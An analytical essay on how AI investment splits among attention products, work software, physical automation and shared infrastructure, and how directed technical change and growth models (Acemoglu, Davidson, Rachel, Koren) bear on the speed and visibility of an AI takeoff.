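# Where AI investment flows and what that means for the shape of takeoff

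## The question: four places AI money can go

Investment in artificial intelligence (AI) pays for chatbots, systems that rank social media feeds, programming tools, robots, and the data centers they all run on. Melissa Otto of S&P Global forecasts that technology companies will spend $790 billion on infrastructure in 2026, almost double the $404 billion of 2025 (cited in Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). Many researchers expect AI to transform science and the economy, but they disagree about how abruptly. How companies divide their spending among products could affect how fast the change happens and how easy it is to predict.

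These researchers use "takeoff" to mean the period in which AI goes from having modest effects to transforming research and the economy. The shape of a takeoff is how fast, smooth and visible it is.

### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the classic definition of AI takeoff in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to Matthew Barnett's survey *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, Bostrom measured takeoff as the clock time between a system at roughly human level and one vastly more intelligent than all of humanity combined. Both ends of that interval are hard to define precisely, so Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, which models how AI investment and automation reinforce each other, splits the question in two.

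Capability takeoff is the rise in what AI systems are able to do, whether or not anyone uses them. Davidson's main measure of it is the number of years between when AI could readily take over a fifth of cognitive tasks and when it could readily take over all of them. He weights each task by the total people earned from doing it in 2020. AI could "readily" take over a task if adapting the workflow would be profitable and would take an organization less than a year.

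Impact takeoff is the rise in AI's actual effect on the economy and the world. Davidson measures it by economic output, specifically the time it takes annual growth to go from 5% to 20%. World growth has recently been about 3%. Under an older definition from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

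A fast capability takeoff makes a fast impact takeoff more likely but doesn't guarantee one. Regulation, safety worries or a shortage of equipment could keep very capable systems out of the economy for decades. Impact can also rise faster than capability if more advanced systems spread with less delay than their predecessors did. Davidson's summary, *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, adds that deployment decisions affect impact much more than they affect capability. Choosing which products to fund is largely a deployment decision.

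Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, prefers a different measure of impact. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, she asks how quickly physical technology, such as batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft, would improve once AI could do all the intellectual work of the scientists in those fields. On the "fast" view, AI improves itself through software alone for some months while physical technology hardly changes. Centuries' worth of inventions then arrive within months or even days. On the "slow" view, the feedback loop also needs machines to take over the physical work of making AI, so progress is more gradual and people see physical signs of it earlier. Cotra suspects most skeptics hold a third view, on which automated science speeds up progress modestly or only maintains its existing pace. On the slow view, it matters whether investors are funding robots,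 because the feedback loop depends on machines doing physical work.

### The four destinations

An attention product, such as Instagram, earns money from the time people spend on it, usually through advertising, and is often free. Instagram's owner, Meta, uses AI to keep people engaged and to target advertisements. Sharma and Kyal (2026), analysts who follow the company's accounts, credit those AI improvements with helping its core business.

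Work software is AI that companies or workers buy to do or assist with office work, including programming. One example is OpenAI's Codex, which writes and edits computer code.

Physical automation is AI that runs machines doing physical work, such as self-driving trucks and robots that pick parcels off warehouse shelves. "Industrial automation" is the narrower term for such machines in factories, warehouses and mines.

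The general layer consists of the models, chips and data centers that all AI products share, and the research that improves them. When a new data center opens, for example, nobody can say for certain whether its chips will be used over the next few years to rank videos, write code or train a robot.

The categories describe products and assets, and one company can span several. OpenAI makes Codex, trains the models beneath it and runs ChatGPT, a chatbot that more than a billion people use. ChatGPT alone spans two categories. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) sorts messages by whether the user wants information ("asking") or wants a task done ("doing"). It reports that people are more than twice as likely to use the chatbot for doing at work as outside it, where asking is the most common use. The same person may use one subscription to edit a contract in the morning and plan a holiday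 in the evening.

A robotaxi service does physical work but sells to consumers, so a consumer product is not always an attention product. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, had opened driverless rides to the public in 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It completed 1,528,823 rides in California alone that month, according to state regulator data cited in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Waymo courts its riders much as a streaming service would. *Waymo launches a $29.99/month subscription for its most frequent robotaxi riders* (Popa, 2026) describes a plan with priority matching, free cancellations and loyalty credits.

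### Funding, revenue and use

Much of the confusion about where AI money goes comes from treating where investors and companies put their money, where revenue comes from, and what people use the AI for as the same thing. Meta's accounts for the third quarter of 2026 show how much these can differ.

Meta took in $64.60 billion in the third quarter, of which $63.06 billion, or about 98%, came from advertising, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Its capital expenditure over the same three months was $34.91 billion, more than half of its revenue, as it continued to build AI infrastructure. Meta therefore earns almost all its revenue from attention but spends a large part of its money on the general layer. Its AI improves engagement and ad targeting, but Meta also released its first frontier model, Muse Wonder, that October, and people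 can use such a model for many purposes.

Sorting investment by the investing company's main source of revenue puts the whole $34.91 billion under attention products, while sorting by asset puts almost none of it there. The arithmetic is correct either way, but the two methods lead to opposite conclusions about what capital favors.

The funding can come from more than one place. Meta pays for much of its building with advertising income, but in this quarter its free cash flow, the cash left after such spending, fell to minus $2.1 billion from $10.6 billion a year earlier. Gerut reports that the company would move money out of its loss-making virtual reality business and create a new class of stock to keep the AI effort going. Advertising income from Instagram can therefore help fund a model that writes software.

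Usage records also give an incomplete picture. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's data, reports that work fell from 51.6% to 32.2% of requests to the consumer version of ChatGPT. This doesn't establish a shift from work to leisure across all of OpenAI's products, because OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only accounts that individuals generally manage. It excludes company accounts and Codex, and OpenAI warns that the sample probably underrepresents business and technical use. The number of work requests could also have risen while their share fell, if other requests grew faster. Finally, message counts don't measure the economic value of requests, so a request for a birthday poem counts as much as one for legal analysis.

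### Some terms from economics

A small bakery can illustrate the economic terms. Suppose a friend gives the baker $20,000 for a fifth of the business, hoping to sell that stake for more some years later. This is roughly what venture capitalists do when they put money into young companies in return for part ownership. If the baker spends $15,000 on an oven that will last for years, that is capital expenditure, a company's spending on long-lived assets. The remaining $5,000 may go on wages and flour, which are not capital expenditure.

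The methods handbook of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology* makes the same distinction, counting equipment, buildings and software as capital inputs but excluding financial capital. Adding the two kinds of capital together can count AI money twice. A startup may raise venture capital and spend it on renting chips from a cloud company that has already recorded buying those chips as capital expenditure. The sum of the venture capital and the capital expenditure would overstate how much has been built.

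If the baker buys a second oven, hires a second worker and sells twice as much bread, the bakery has grown without becoming any more efficient. If she rearranges the baking schedule and gets 10% more loaves from the same oven and the same hours, her total factor productivity has risen by 10%. The term means output growth that additional inputs do not explain, and economists use it as a measure of technical progress. In the version that the Bureau of Labor Statistics takes from the economist Robert Solow, output is Q = A × f(K, L), where K is capital, L is labor and A is the state of technology. The growth of A is what remains after subtracting the inputs:

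ΔA/A = ΔQ/Q − ω_K × ΔK/K − ω_L × ΔL/L

The weights ω_K and ω_L are capital's and labor's shares of the value of output, and they sum to 1. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026), output in the US private nonfarm business sector grew 2.6% in 2025 and combined inputs grew 1.7%, leaving a remainder of 0.8% (the figures are rounded). The remainder is a rough gauge of new technology, since it also includes better management and economies of scale.

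It also matters which term of the equation AI spending enters. Buying a data center raises K, which can raise output while A stays the same. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, makes this point about 2025, when growth in total factor productivity slowed from 1.5% to 0.8%. Total factor productivity contributed 0.8 percentage points to growth in output per hour that year, slightly less than the 0.9 points from more capital per hour of work, which reflected spending on AI among other things.

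The elasticity of substitution is a number saying how easily one input or task can replace another. Butter and margarine have a high one in a bakery, because the baker will switch when one gets dearer. Dough and oven time have a low one. Below 1, each input limits what the other can add. For an elasticity of one half, and inputs of equal importance, the standard formula reduces to

Y = 2 / (1/X + 1/Z)

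Let X be dough, Z oven time and Y bread. One unit each of dough and oven time makes one unit of bread. Ten units of dough make only about 1.8 units of bread, and no amount of dough will make 2 without more oven time. Oven time is what economists call a weak link, a slowly improving task or input that limits total output because nothing else can substitute for it.

The *Takeoff speeds report* applies the same arithmetic to the world economy. Davidson gives the example of building a house, which requires physical inputs that no amount of thinking can replace. In his growth model, if physical capital and technology stay fixed while cognitive labor increases without limit, world output rises only about fourfold. More physical capital or better technology raises that ceiling. The fourfold figure depends on the model's assumptions, and AI able to do that much cognitive work would presumably use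 some of it to improve technology.

### How the split might matter

Allocation could affect takeoff through growth, through warning signs, and through the settings in which AI systems operate.

The growth route starts from a feedback loop that Davidson describes in his slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*: better AI automates more tasks, which has more economic impact, which attracts more investment, which pays for better AI. Some products may feed this loop more than others. Software that speeds up chip design feeds it directly, while an entertainment app feeds it mainly through revenue, though that revenue may be very large. Physical automation matters here because if AI makes office work nearly free but leaves construction and manufacturing unchanged, those activities may become weak links that limit how fast everything else can grow.

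The route through warning signs concerns whether governments and the public would notice a takeoff in time to respond. Economic data lag behind AI capabilities, and can do so even when AI improves steadily. The essay *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and the rest. As an invented example, if the AI-driven part starts at 1% of the economy and doubles every year while the rest grows by 3% a year, total growth is about 4% in the first year, 15% in the fifth and 37% in the seventh. Growth looks almost ordinary for the first two years, even though the AI-driven part grows at the same rate throughout. Where investment goes may lengthen or shorten the period when growth looks ordinary. A free app adds to measured output mostly through the advertisements it carries, however much it changes people's days, whereas people can see a driverless car on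 the street.

Deployment settings matter because the same model can cause different kinds of harm in different places, and different people are in a position to notice. In August 2026 Meta agreed to settle litigation by US state attorneys general over social media and teenagers' mental health, at a cost that Gerut puts at about $18 billion over the next decade. The case concerned social media, and a settlement does not establish causation, but it illustrates the kind of harm that people allege against attention products, which builds up slowly across many users and is hard to trace to any single event. When a robotaxi hits a cyclist, the time and place are known and there is a police report. Work software may have access to a company's files and code, where a mistake could go unnoticed until someone audits them.

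All of this would matter less if money were spread evenly, and there are reasons to think it isn't. Directed technical change is the economic theory that profit determines which kinds of technology get invented and improved, as well as how much. In this theory, a market size effect pulls innovation toward technologies that have more users or work with a more abundant input, and a price effect pulls it toward technologies whose output is scarce and therefore expensive.

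The hypothesis to test is that capital favors attention products over industrial automation. One reason it might is that software is easier to deploy. Meta's apps reach 3.64 billion people a day, and a better ranking system can reach all of them without anyone installing a machine, while robots have to be installed one factory at a time. But physical labor is expensive, which gives investors a reason to want robots. The hypothesis also compares only two of the four destinations, so it could be true even if most of the money goes into work software or the general layer. Any test also has to specify whether "favors" refers to funding, revenue or use.

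## What theory says about the direction of innovation

A company with a team of AI researchers can have them improve a video recommender or a warehouse robot, and it tends to choose whichever it expects to earn more from. *Directed Technical Change*, by the economist Daron Acemoglu (2002), models how such choices add up across an economy. In his model, a bigger market can attract less innovation.

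### Acemoglu's model

The model has two kinds of technology, each used with a different input. In one application, the inputs are college graduates and workers without degrees. Graduates use machines designed for them to produce one good, and the other workers use different machines to produce another. An inventor can design either kind of machine and earns the profit from selling it.

Let L₂ be the number of graduates and L₁ the number of other workers. N₂ and N₁ are the number of kinds of machine available to each group, and p₂ and p₁ are the prices of the two goods. The profit from a new graduate machine, relative to a new machine for other workers, is

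π₂/π₁ = (p₂/p₁)^(1/β) × (L₂/L₁)

where β is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how much production depends on workers rather than machines. The L₂/L₁ term is the market size effect, since graduates are the customers for graduate machines, and the price term is the price effect.

These effects pull in opposite directions. When the number of graduates rises, they produce more of their good and its price falls. How far it falls depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of worker. Substituting for the prices, and leaving out constants, gives

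π₂/π₁ = (N₂/N₁)^(−1/σ) × (L₂/L₁)^((σ−1)/σ)

Inventors move toward the more profitable kind of machine. Each new machine adds to the supply of the good it helps make and lowers that good's price, so the profits converge. If both kinds of machine are equally easy to invent, they become equal when

N₂/N₁ = (L₂/L₁)^(σ−1)

*Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu 2023) generalizes the model and gets the same exponent when past research in a field gives that field no special advantage in future research.

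Suppose the two sides start out equal and the number of graduates doubles relative to other workers.

| σ | Price effect | Profit ratio before inventors respond | Technology ratio after they respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 1.59 | 4.00 |

At σ = 2, doubling the market size would double the profit ratio if prices stayed the same, but the price effect removes more than half of that gain. Machines for graduates are still 1.41 times as profitable as the alternative, so inventors keep switching to them until relative technology has doubled. At σ = 0.5, the price effect is strong enough to halve the profit ratio, so inventors switch away from machines for graduates, and relative technology falls to about 0.71 of its old level.

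Even then, the change in technology helps graduates' relative pay. At σ = 0.5, doubling their numbers would cut their relative wage to 0.25 of its old level if technology stood still, but only to about 0.35 once inventors have responded. With fewer new machines, the graduates' good stays scarcer, so its price falls less. Acemoglu shows that the change in technology in this model raises the relative pay of the input that became more abundant, whatever the value of σ. When σ is above 2, the effect is large enough that a group's relative wage rises as its numbers grow. He uses this result to explain why technology has favored skilled workers for decades even though their supply has grown quickly.

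### Attention products against industrial automation

Acemoglu's model can be stretched to compare social media with factory robots, though he did not design it for that. Attention products could be the technology that works with people's screen time, and industrial automation the technology that works with factories, warehouses and mines. The fit is loose, partly because people don't earn a wage for watching videos. (In the economist Łukasz Rachel's growth model, innovation competes for leisure time directly.) Robots also replace workers, while each machine in Acemoglu's model works alongside its input.

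In the model, a bigger market attracts more innovation only if the elasticity of substitution, σ, is above 1. Attention products have a large market because billions of people already have phones, but videos are a poor substitute for food or cement. If σ between attention products and industrial output were 0.5, growth in screen time would lower the value of further entertainment faster than it enlarged the market, and inventors would turn toward robots.

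In his lecture notes for MIT's *14.452 Economic Growth*, Acemoglu suggests that the market size effect will often be the stronger one, but he is discussing inputs in general. In *Distorted Innovation*, he estimates σ for automation technologies, medical research on different diseases, and clean and fossil-fuel car technology. None of those estimates measures how easily entertainment substitutes for factory output, so even the direction of the market size argument is uncertain here.

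Scarce industrial labor pushes innovation in the other direction. The economist John Hicks argued in 1932 that when an input becomes expensive, people invent ways to use less of it. Historians have made similar arguments about the nineteenth-century United States, where skilled labor was scarce, and about Britain, which may have industrialized first because its workers cost more than those elsewhere. On this view, a factory owner who can't find welders should be willing to pay a lot for a welding robot. But the owner could instead move production to a country with more welders, which would weaken the incentive to develop such robots.

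The cost and speed of building are easier to interpret. The model includes a term, η, for how much new technology a given amount of research produces. With everything else equal,

N₂/N₁ = (η₂/η₁)^σ

Unlike market size, ease of invention pushes innovation in the same direction at any σ, toward the technology that is easier to improve. If researchers produce software improvements twice as fast as robot improvements, software technology rises relative to robot technology by a factor of 4 at σ = 2 and about 1.4 at σ = 0.5. A social media company can try a new ranking system on some of its users this week, whereas a robot maker may have to redesign a gripper, order parts and wait for a factory to schedule a trial. This seems like a good reason to expect more innovation in software than in machines, but not more in attention products than in work software, which is also quick to build and test.

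The direction of innovation also depends on how much of the gain the inventor keeps. The 2023 model represents this with a markup, the percentage by which a machine's price exceeds the cost of making it. Under fairly weak conditions, a higher markup attracts more research. Software probably has a higher markup than robots, because serving one more user costs very little, while every robot needs motors and metal. But even if a software company keeps most of its revenue, that revenue may be a small part of the benefit to users. If someone would pay $20 a month for an app that is free, its owner still earns only what advertisers will pay for that person's attention. A robot maker can charge a factory for some of the wages its robots save.

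### When the market chooses badly

The market could favor one technology for good reasons. In the 2023 paper, Acemoglu asks how a planner who cared about everyone's welfare, but could control only where scientists work, would divide research. Let μ be the markup in each sector and τ the harm its technology does to outsiders, as a fraction of what the technology adds to output. Without path dependence, the planner's technology ratio divided by the market's is

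[(μ₁/μ₂) × (1 + μ₂)/(1 + μ₁) × (1 − τ₂)/(1 − τ₁)]^σ

Suppose neither technology harms outsiders, but one sector charges a 50% markup and the other 25%. The bracket is then 0.6, and at σ = 2 the planner would want only 0.36 times as much technology in the high-markup sector, relative to the other sector, as the market provides. Inventors pursue the higher markup even though much of it is a transfer from buyers to sellers. If instead the markups were equal and one technology did harm worth a fifth of its contribution, the planner would want 0.64 times as much of that technology, relative to the other, as the market provides.

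If attention products have high markups and also harm people who have no say in their design, theory gives two reasons to think they get too much research. Both premises need evidence, and benefits that sellers don't capture would be a reason to think these products get too little. Industrial automation can also do harm, for example if it displaces workers who then struggle to find other jobs.

Path dependence means that past advances in a field make further advances in that field easier. Acemoglu represents its strength by δ, and the exponent on relative supply becomes (σ − 1)/(1 − δσ). At σ = 2, raising δ from 0 to 0.25 raises the exponent from 1 to 2, so doubling relative supply quadruples relative technology instead of doubling it. If δ exceeds 1/σ, the balance between the fields is unstable. From almost any starting point, only one technology ends up advancing, so an early lead may decide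 which one.

Below that threshold, path dependence doesn't make the market wrong by itself in this model. It amplifies mistakes that come from markups and harms.

How strong this effect is for AI depends a lot on the general layer. When δ is zero, knowledge from each field contributes equally to new inventions in either one. If advertising pays for a better vision model and robot makers can use the same model to recognize parcels, δ should be low. Other knowledge doesn't transfer between fields. Records of which videos people finish watching won't help a robot learn how hard to grip a glass, but a company that has spent ten years collecting them will find it easier to keep improving its videos.

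Researchers' tastes can also push a field in one direction. Acemoglu suggests that many AI researchers see matching human performance as the most prestigious achievement, which encourages work on automation over tools that help people. He leaves this out of his calculations because it is hard to tell in advance whether an exciting research area is a fad.

### Races into crowded fields

Even inventors who collect the full social value of their work can crowd into the wrong problems. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) models a fixed number of researchers choosing among open problems. In its simplest example, a researcher working alone on a problem solves it with probability 3/8. Two researchers working on the same problem solve it with probability only 1/2, because they partly duplicate each other's work.

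Suppose there are two researchers and two problems, one worth 3 and the other worth 1.5. The expected total value is 3/8 × 4.5, or about 1.69, if they split up, but only 1.5 if both work on the bigger problem. Both still choose the bigger problem if they care about their own share, because each can expect 0.75 from joining the other there and only about 0.56 from working alone on the smaller one. Much of the second researcher's gain comes out of the first one's expected share.

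Hopenhayn and Squintani add that a good problem keeps its value if people leave it for later. A planner would take this into account, but a researcher who waits will probably see someone else solve it. In a version where researchers never move on to new problems, they calculate that the best allocation would produce up to about 20% more value than the competitive one. They expect much larger losses when researchers do move between problems. Patents don't fix this, because they reward solving a problem, and nobody owns a problem that is still open.

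The assumption of a fixed pool seems reasonable for AI over a year or two, since training experienced researchers and building chip factories takes time, but it is less convincing over a decade. Hopenhayn and Squintani also define a "hot" field by its expected return on research effort, so a field can be hot because its problems are easy or cheap to solve, even if none of them is very valuable.

*The direction of innovation* (Bryan and Lemus, 2017) finds a similar pull toward easy projects of lower value, as well as a pull toward difficult projects when the inventor can keep more of the social value. *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation* (Bryan, Lemus and Marshall, 2022) shows how a boom can make the race worse. In its example, a vaccine is worth 10 and a treatment drug 6, and whichever arrives second loses half its value. Inventing the vaccine first yields a total of 10 + 3 =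 13, while inventing the drug first yields 6 + 5 = 11. If the drug is quicker to develop, each company is tempted to work on it before a rival does. The higher rewards in a boom attract more companies, which makes it more important to be first with something.

The same paper estimates that 74% more companies would have worked on Covid-19 vaccines in the first half of 2020 under the socially best allocation. Companies capture only part of a vaccine's social value, and most of the gap disappears when the model lets them capture all of it, so racing had a fairly modest effect in this case.

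If AI investment works similarly, a boom should push companies toward products they can launch in months and away from ones that take years. That would hurt industrial robotics, but it would help programming assistants as much as entertainment apps. Robotics companies could also start racing each other if investors came to see robotics as the next major opportunity.

### The argument over worker-friendly AI

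Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) argue in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* that companies invest too much in automating work and too little in tools that make workers more capable. They call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do.

They sort technologies into five kinds. Labor-augmenting technologies, such as an electric cable stripper, help an electrician do her existing job faster. Capital-augmenting technologies, such as a lighter, faster cable stripper, improve the machine she already uses. Automation technologies, such as a robot that installs cable, do the job without her. New task-creating technologies, such as fiber-optic networks, create work that needs new expertise. Expertise-leveling technologies let less expert people do what experts used to do. Their example is the pulse oximeter, which lets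 a medical technician read a patient's blood oxygen, a task that once took a blood draw, a laboratory and a doctor or nurse.

Only technology that creates new tasks counts as unambiguously pro-worker. Faster tools can lower prices by more than they raise output, which would reduce pay, and technology that levels expertise exposes experts to new competition. New tasks have mattered a great deal historically. By one estimate the paper cites, more than six in ten Americans employed in 2018 worked in occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940.

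One possible reason companies don't buy useful pro-worker tools is that some workers earn more than they could elsewhere, and automation lets an employer stop paying that premium. Suppose a technician earns $30 an hour and would produce, and earn, $20 an hour in her next-best job. A machine that does the same work for $25 an hour saves the employer $5 but leaves the economy as a whole $5 worse off, because it uses $25 of resources to free up labor worth $20. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that companies do aim automation at tasks where workers earn this premium.

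The leading AI companies have an incentive to focus on automation software because they have become good at building and selling it, and startups that build on their platforms may follow them. Acemoglu and colleagues also blame this focus on an ideology in computer science that treats artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that exceed all human capabilities, as the field's highest goal.

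The evidence on where AI investment is going is weak. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that no authoritative estimates exist and that they are relying on anecdotes. Their confidence also varies between versions of the paper. In the Brookings abstract, they state that market failures lead to underinvestment in pro-worker AI, while in the National Bureau of Economic Research version they write only that market failures "may" do so.

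In a reply, the economist Joshua Gans argues that their definition is paradoxical because it requires a technology to make workers more capable and their expertise more valuable. Expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, and helping more people become capable makes it less scarce. He points out that education does the same, yet nobody concludes that universal literacy was bad for workers.

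This is a good objection to using "pro-worker" as a test of which technologies deserve support, but a weaker objection to the five categories. Acemoglu and colleagues say expertise-leveling has mixed effects and acknowledge that it often raises the pay of less expert workers. New tasks also avoid the paradox for a while, because demand for the new expertise appears before many people have it.

Gans also doubts that anyone can predict which technologies will help workers, and the original paper offers some support for this. In it, Acemoglu and colleagues praise Empowerment Companion, an AI assistant that guides custodial workers through their tasks, and criticize Amazon Flex, an app through which Amazon hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. Yet they guess that there isn't much technological difference between the two. They can't say whether employers will eventually use the assistant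 to monitor workers too, so a government that subsidized it might end up paying for surveillance.

His last objection is that a case for intervention should identify something the market fails to price, such as pollution from fossil fuels. He sees no clear link between such a failure and the paper's policies, which include more competition, tax reform and looser occupational licensing. I think he is right about several of the policies, but the $30 technician is an example of such a failure. The case for intervention still lacks evidence of how common her situation is in the work that AI could take over.

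The disagreement is narrower than the tone suggests. In an earlier post, *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, Gans noted that he and Andrew Leigh had also argued in a 2019 book that the direction of technology is partly a choice. He mainly doubts that governments know enough to choose well.

Neither side claims that industry gets too little automation. Acemoglu and colleagues would count a cable-installing robot as automation, and the 2023 paper gives industrial automation as an example of technology the market may overfund. Someone who thinks investors neglect factories in favor of social media has nearly the opposite worry. Both could be right if most automation money went into office software, leaving factories short of robots and office workers short of tools that build on their expertise. Evidence that AI companies want to automate jobs doesn't show that they favor products designed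 to hold people's attention, which fall outside a debate about tools for work.

### How users choose what to adopt

Inventors profit only from tools that people use, and people don't necessarily want help with whatever takes up most of their day. *The Directions of Technical Change* (Koren, Bárány and Wohak, 2026) models a worker deciding whether to use an AI tool that performs certain tasks in fixed proportions. She has to spend time instructing the tool and checking its results, so she adopts it only if it adds more than she could have produced herself in that time.

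Her decision depends on what Koren and colleagues call shadow prices. The shadow price of a task is how much her total output would rise if she could do slightly more of it. In one version of the model, a task's shadow price is proportional to

(importance of the task / skill at the task)^(1/(γ + σ))

where γ measures how easily she can shift effort between tasks and σ, in this model, measures how easily one task can replace another in her job.

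With γ = 0.5 and σ = 1.5, a programmer whose job values code and documentation equally, but who is four times as skilled at coding, would spend about 59% of her time on code. A little more documentation would be worth twice as much to her as the same amount of extra code. A documentation tool therefore needs only half the capability of a coding tool to be worth using, and a developer who looked only at how she spends her time would wrongly build the coding tool first.

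Under this model, adoption could also spread suddenly. Koren and colleagues measure the mismatch between a tool's mix of tasks and a worker's needs as an angle, with zero degrees a perfect match. When AI is 1% more capable than the minimum for any use, the worker will adopt tools up to about 8 degrees from a perfect match. At 4% above the minimum, the limit is about 16 degrees. Steady progress in capability could therefore produce a burst of adoption, making the impact takeoff look more abrupt than the capability takeoff.

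Other features of the model would soften such a burst. A worker who has just crossed the threshold may use the tool only a little, and she often uses it for just part of her work over a range of capability. Each tool she adopts also raises her productivity, so the next one has to be better to be worth her time. Across the economy, workers with different skills and jobs would cross their thresholds at different times.

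Koren and colleagues take the tool's abilities as given, so they don't explain which tools inventors will build. But their model suggests that work software has an advantage over industrial automation, because an office worker can often start using a chatbot without waiting for her employer's decision, while a warehouse worker who wants a robot to lift heavy boxes has to persuade someone to buy one.

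## Growth models in which innovation competes for leisure time

An app that people use for two more hours a week takes those hours from something else, and some of them may come from paid work. *Leisure-Enhancing Technological Change* (Rachel, 2022) builds this competition for time into a standard growth model. It finds that products designed to capture attention could slow growth considerably even if they receive only a small share of investment. If this is right, the share of capital going to these products is a poor guide to their effect on the economy.

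### How the model works

Rachel's economy contains households, ordinary companies and platforms. Households divide their time between work and leisure, and they enjoy leisure more when they have more free products to fill it, such as television channels and social media sites. In the simplest version, a household's well-being at any moment is

log c + M^ζ × (1 − h)

where c is consumption and h is the fraction of time spent working. M is the number of leisure products, or more loosely their quality, and ζ sets how much better products add to the value of an hour of leisure.

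In this model, higher wages don't change working hours, because people can afford more leisure but lose more pay for each hour of it, and the two effects cancel. Better leisure products reduce working hours. In the long run, hours worked, h, are proportional to M^(−ζ), so at Rachel's value of 0.33 for ζ, doubling M cuts them by about a fifth.

Platforms give their products away because rivals can easily copy them and serving an extra viewer costs nothing. They make money by turning viewers' time into "brand equity", which they sell to ordinary companies. Brand equity is how familiar and attractive a company's products seem to buyers. A company's sales depend on how much brand equity it has relative to its competitors. With Rachel's parameter values, a company that raised its brand equity by 10% while its competitors did nothing would sell about 0.4% more. If they all raised theirs by 10%,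 they would all pay the platforms and none would sell more.

These payments add up to α²χY, where Y is total output, α is capital's share of income (0.35) and χ measures how effective companies believe advertising is (0.07). Platforms therefore take in a little under 0.9% of output, which is close to estimates of what free, ad-supported content costs to produce in the United States. Platforms appear only once the economy is large enough to support them. Rachel sets their arrival at 1950, around the time television spread through American homes.

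Workers can produce ordinary goods, do ordinary research or develop leisure products. Ordinary technology, A, improves according to

dA/dt = L_A × A^ϕ

where L_A is the total number of hours that researchers work and ϕ, which Rachel sets at 0.5, measures how much existing knowledge helps them. Because ϕ is below 1, ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates, and steady progress requires ever more research hours. With ϕ at 0.5, research hours have to double each time A quadruples.

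### The effect on growth

Before platforms appear, hours per person are constant and research hours grow at the same rate as the population, n, which Rachel sets at 1% a year. Technology then grows at n/(1 − ϕ), or 2%.

Once platforms are active, leisure technology and ordinary technology grow at the same long-run rate, g. Hours per person fall at rate ζg, so total research hours grow at n − ζg. That gives g = (n − ζg)/(1 − ϕ), which rearranges to g = n/(1 − ϕ + ζ).

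| Annual long-run growth | Before platforms | With platforms | Formula with platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary technology | 2.0% | 1.2% | n/(1 − ϕ + ζ) |
| Hours worked per person | 0% | −0.4% | −ζn/(1 − ϕ + ζ) |
| Output per person | 2.0% | 0.8% | (1 − ζ)n/(1 − ϕ + ζ) |

Growth in output per person slows more than growth in technology because people also work less. Output per person doubles in about 35 years at 2% annual growth, and in about 86 years at 0.8%. A 40-hour working week would shrink to about 33 hours after half a century. Output here excludes the free products, and GDP also omits most of their value.

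### Fewer researchers and fewer hours

Attention products hold back ordinary technology in two ways, and only one of them lowers its long-run growth rate.

When researchers move to leisure products, the *level* of ordinary technology falls. With Rachel's values, paying for advertising takes about 3.8% of the profit that a new ordinary product would otherwise earn, which makes inventing one less attractive. About 3.8% of all research labor goes to leisure products instead. His equations imply that, if working hours didn't change, ordinary technology would eventually be about 7% lower than otherwise, a loss of roughly four years of progress at 2% a year. Growth would then return to its old rate, because with fewer past discoveries, the remaining researchers would have easier ideas left to find.

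Falling hours lower the *growth rate* of technology for as long as they keep falling. Each 0.1 percentage point of annual decline in hours lowers that rate by 0.2 percentage points. At full strength, this effect reduces the level of technology more within about ten years than the move of researchers ever does.

In the model, AI that improves advertising would lower the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate, because the strength of advertising, χ, doesn't appear in any of the long-run growth formulas. Doubling χ would raise the share of researchers working on leisure products to about 7.5% and roughly double the loss in the level of technology. Hours worked would also fall faster for a while as the extra products arrived, but long-run growth would still be 1.2%. In a May 2019 column, Rachel suggested that machine learning might let platforms keep getting better at targeting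 ads, but he also cited evidence that extra data brings diminishing returns.

None of this requires investors to prefer attention products. Rachel reports that a proxy for leisure's share of research spending more than doubled across industrialized countries between 2005 and 2014, which is one sign that research has moved toward such products. But the proxy includes telecommunications, data processing and computer programming, so growth in work software could have produced much of the increase.

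### How much of the productivity slowdown it explains

Rachel estimates that the attention economy could account for up to half of the slowdown in productivity growth over the past 70 years, or about 0.8 percentage points. He calls the exercise illustrative rather than a formal calibration.

The estimate depends heavily on ζ, which Rachel chooses so that the model reproduces the whole long-run decline in hours worked, about 0.4% a year across countries. He therefore assumes that leisure products caused all of the decline and then calculates its effect on productivity. If they caused only half of it, their effect on the growth of technology would be about 0.4 percentage points instead of 0.8.

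Leisure technologies probably caused only part of the decline in working hours. Hours fell a great deal in the early twentieth century as the five-day week became normal, and Rachel cites an estimate that leisure technology explains only about 7% of the change in time use between 1900 and 1950. Whatever caused the rest may still be reducing hours. One possible cause is that people choose to work less as they get richer, which Rachel's model rules out by having the income and substitution effects of higher wages cancel. Another is that the recreation people pay for has become cheaper. Kopytov, Roussanov and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2020), in *Cheap Thrills*, find that falling recreation prices can explain a large fraction of the decline in hours across rich countries.

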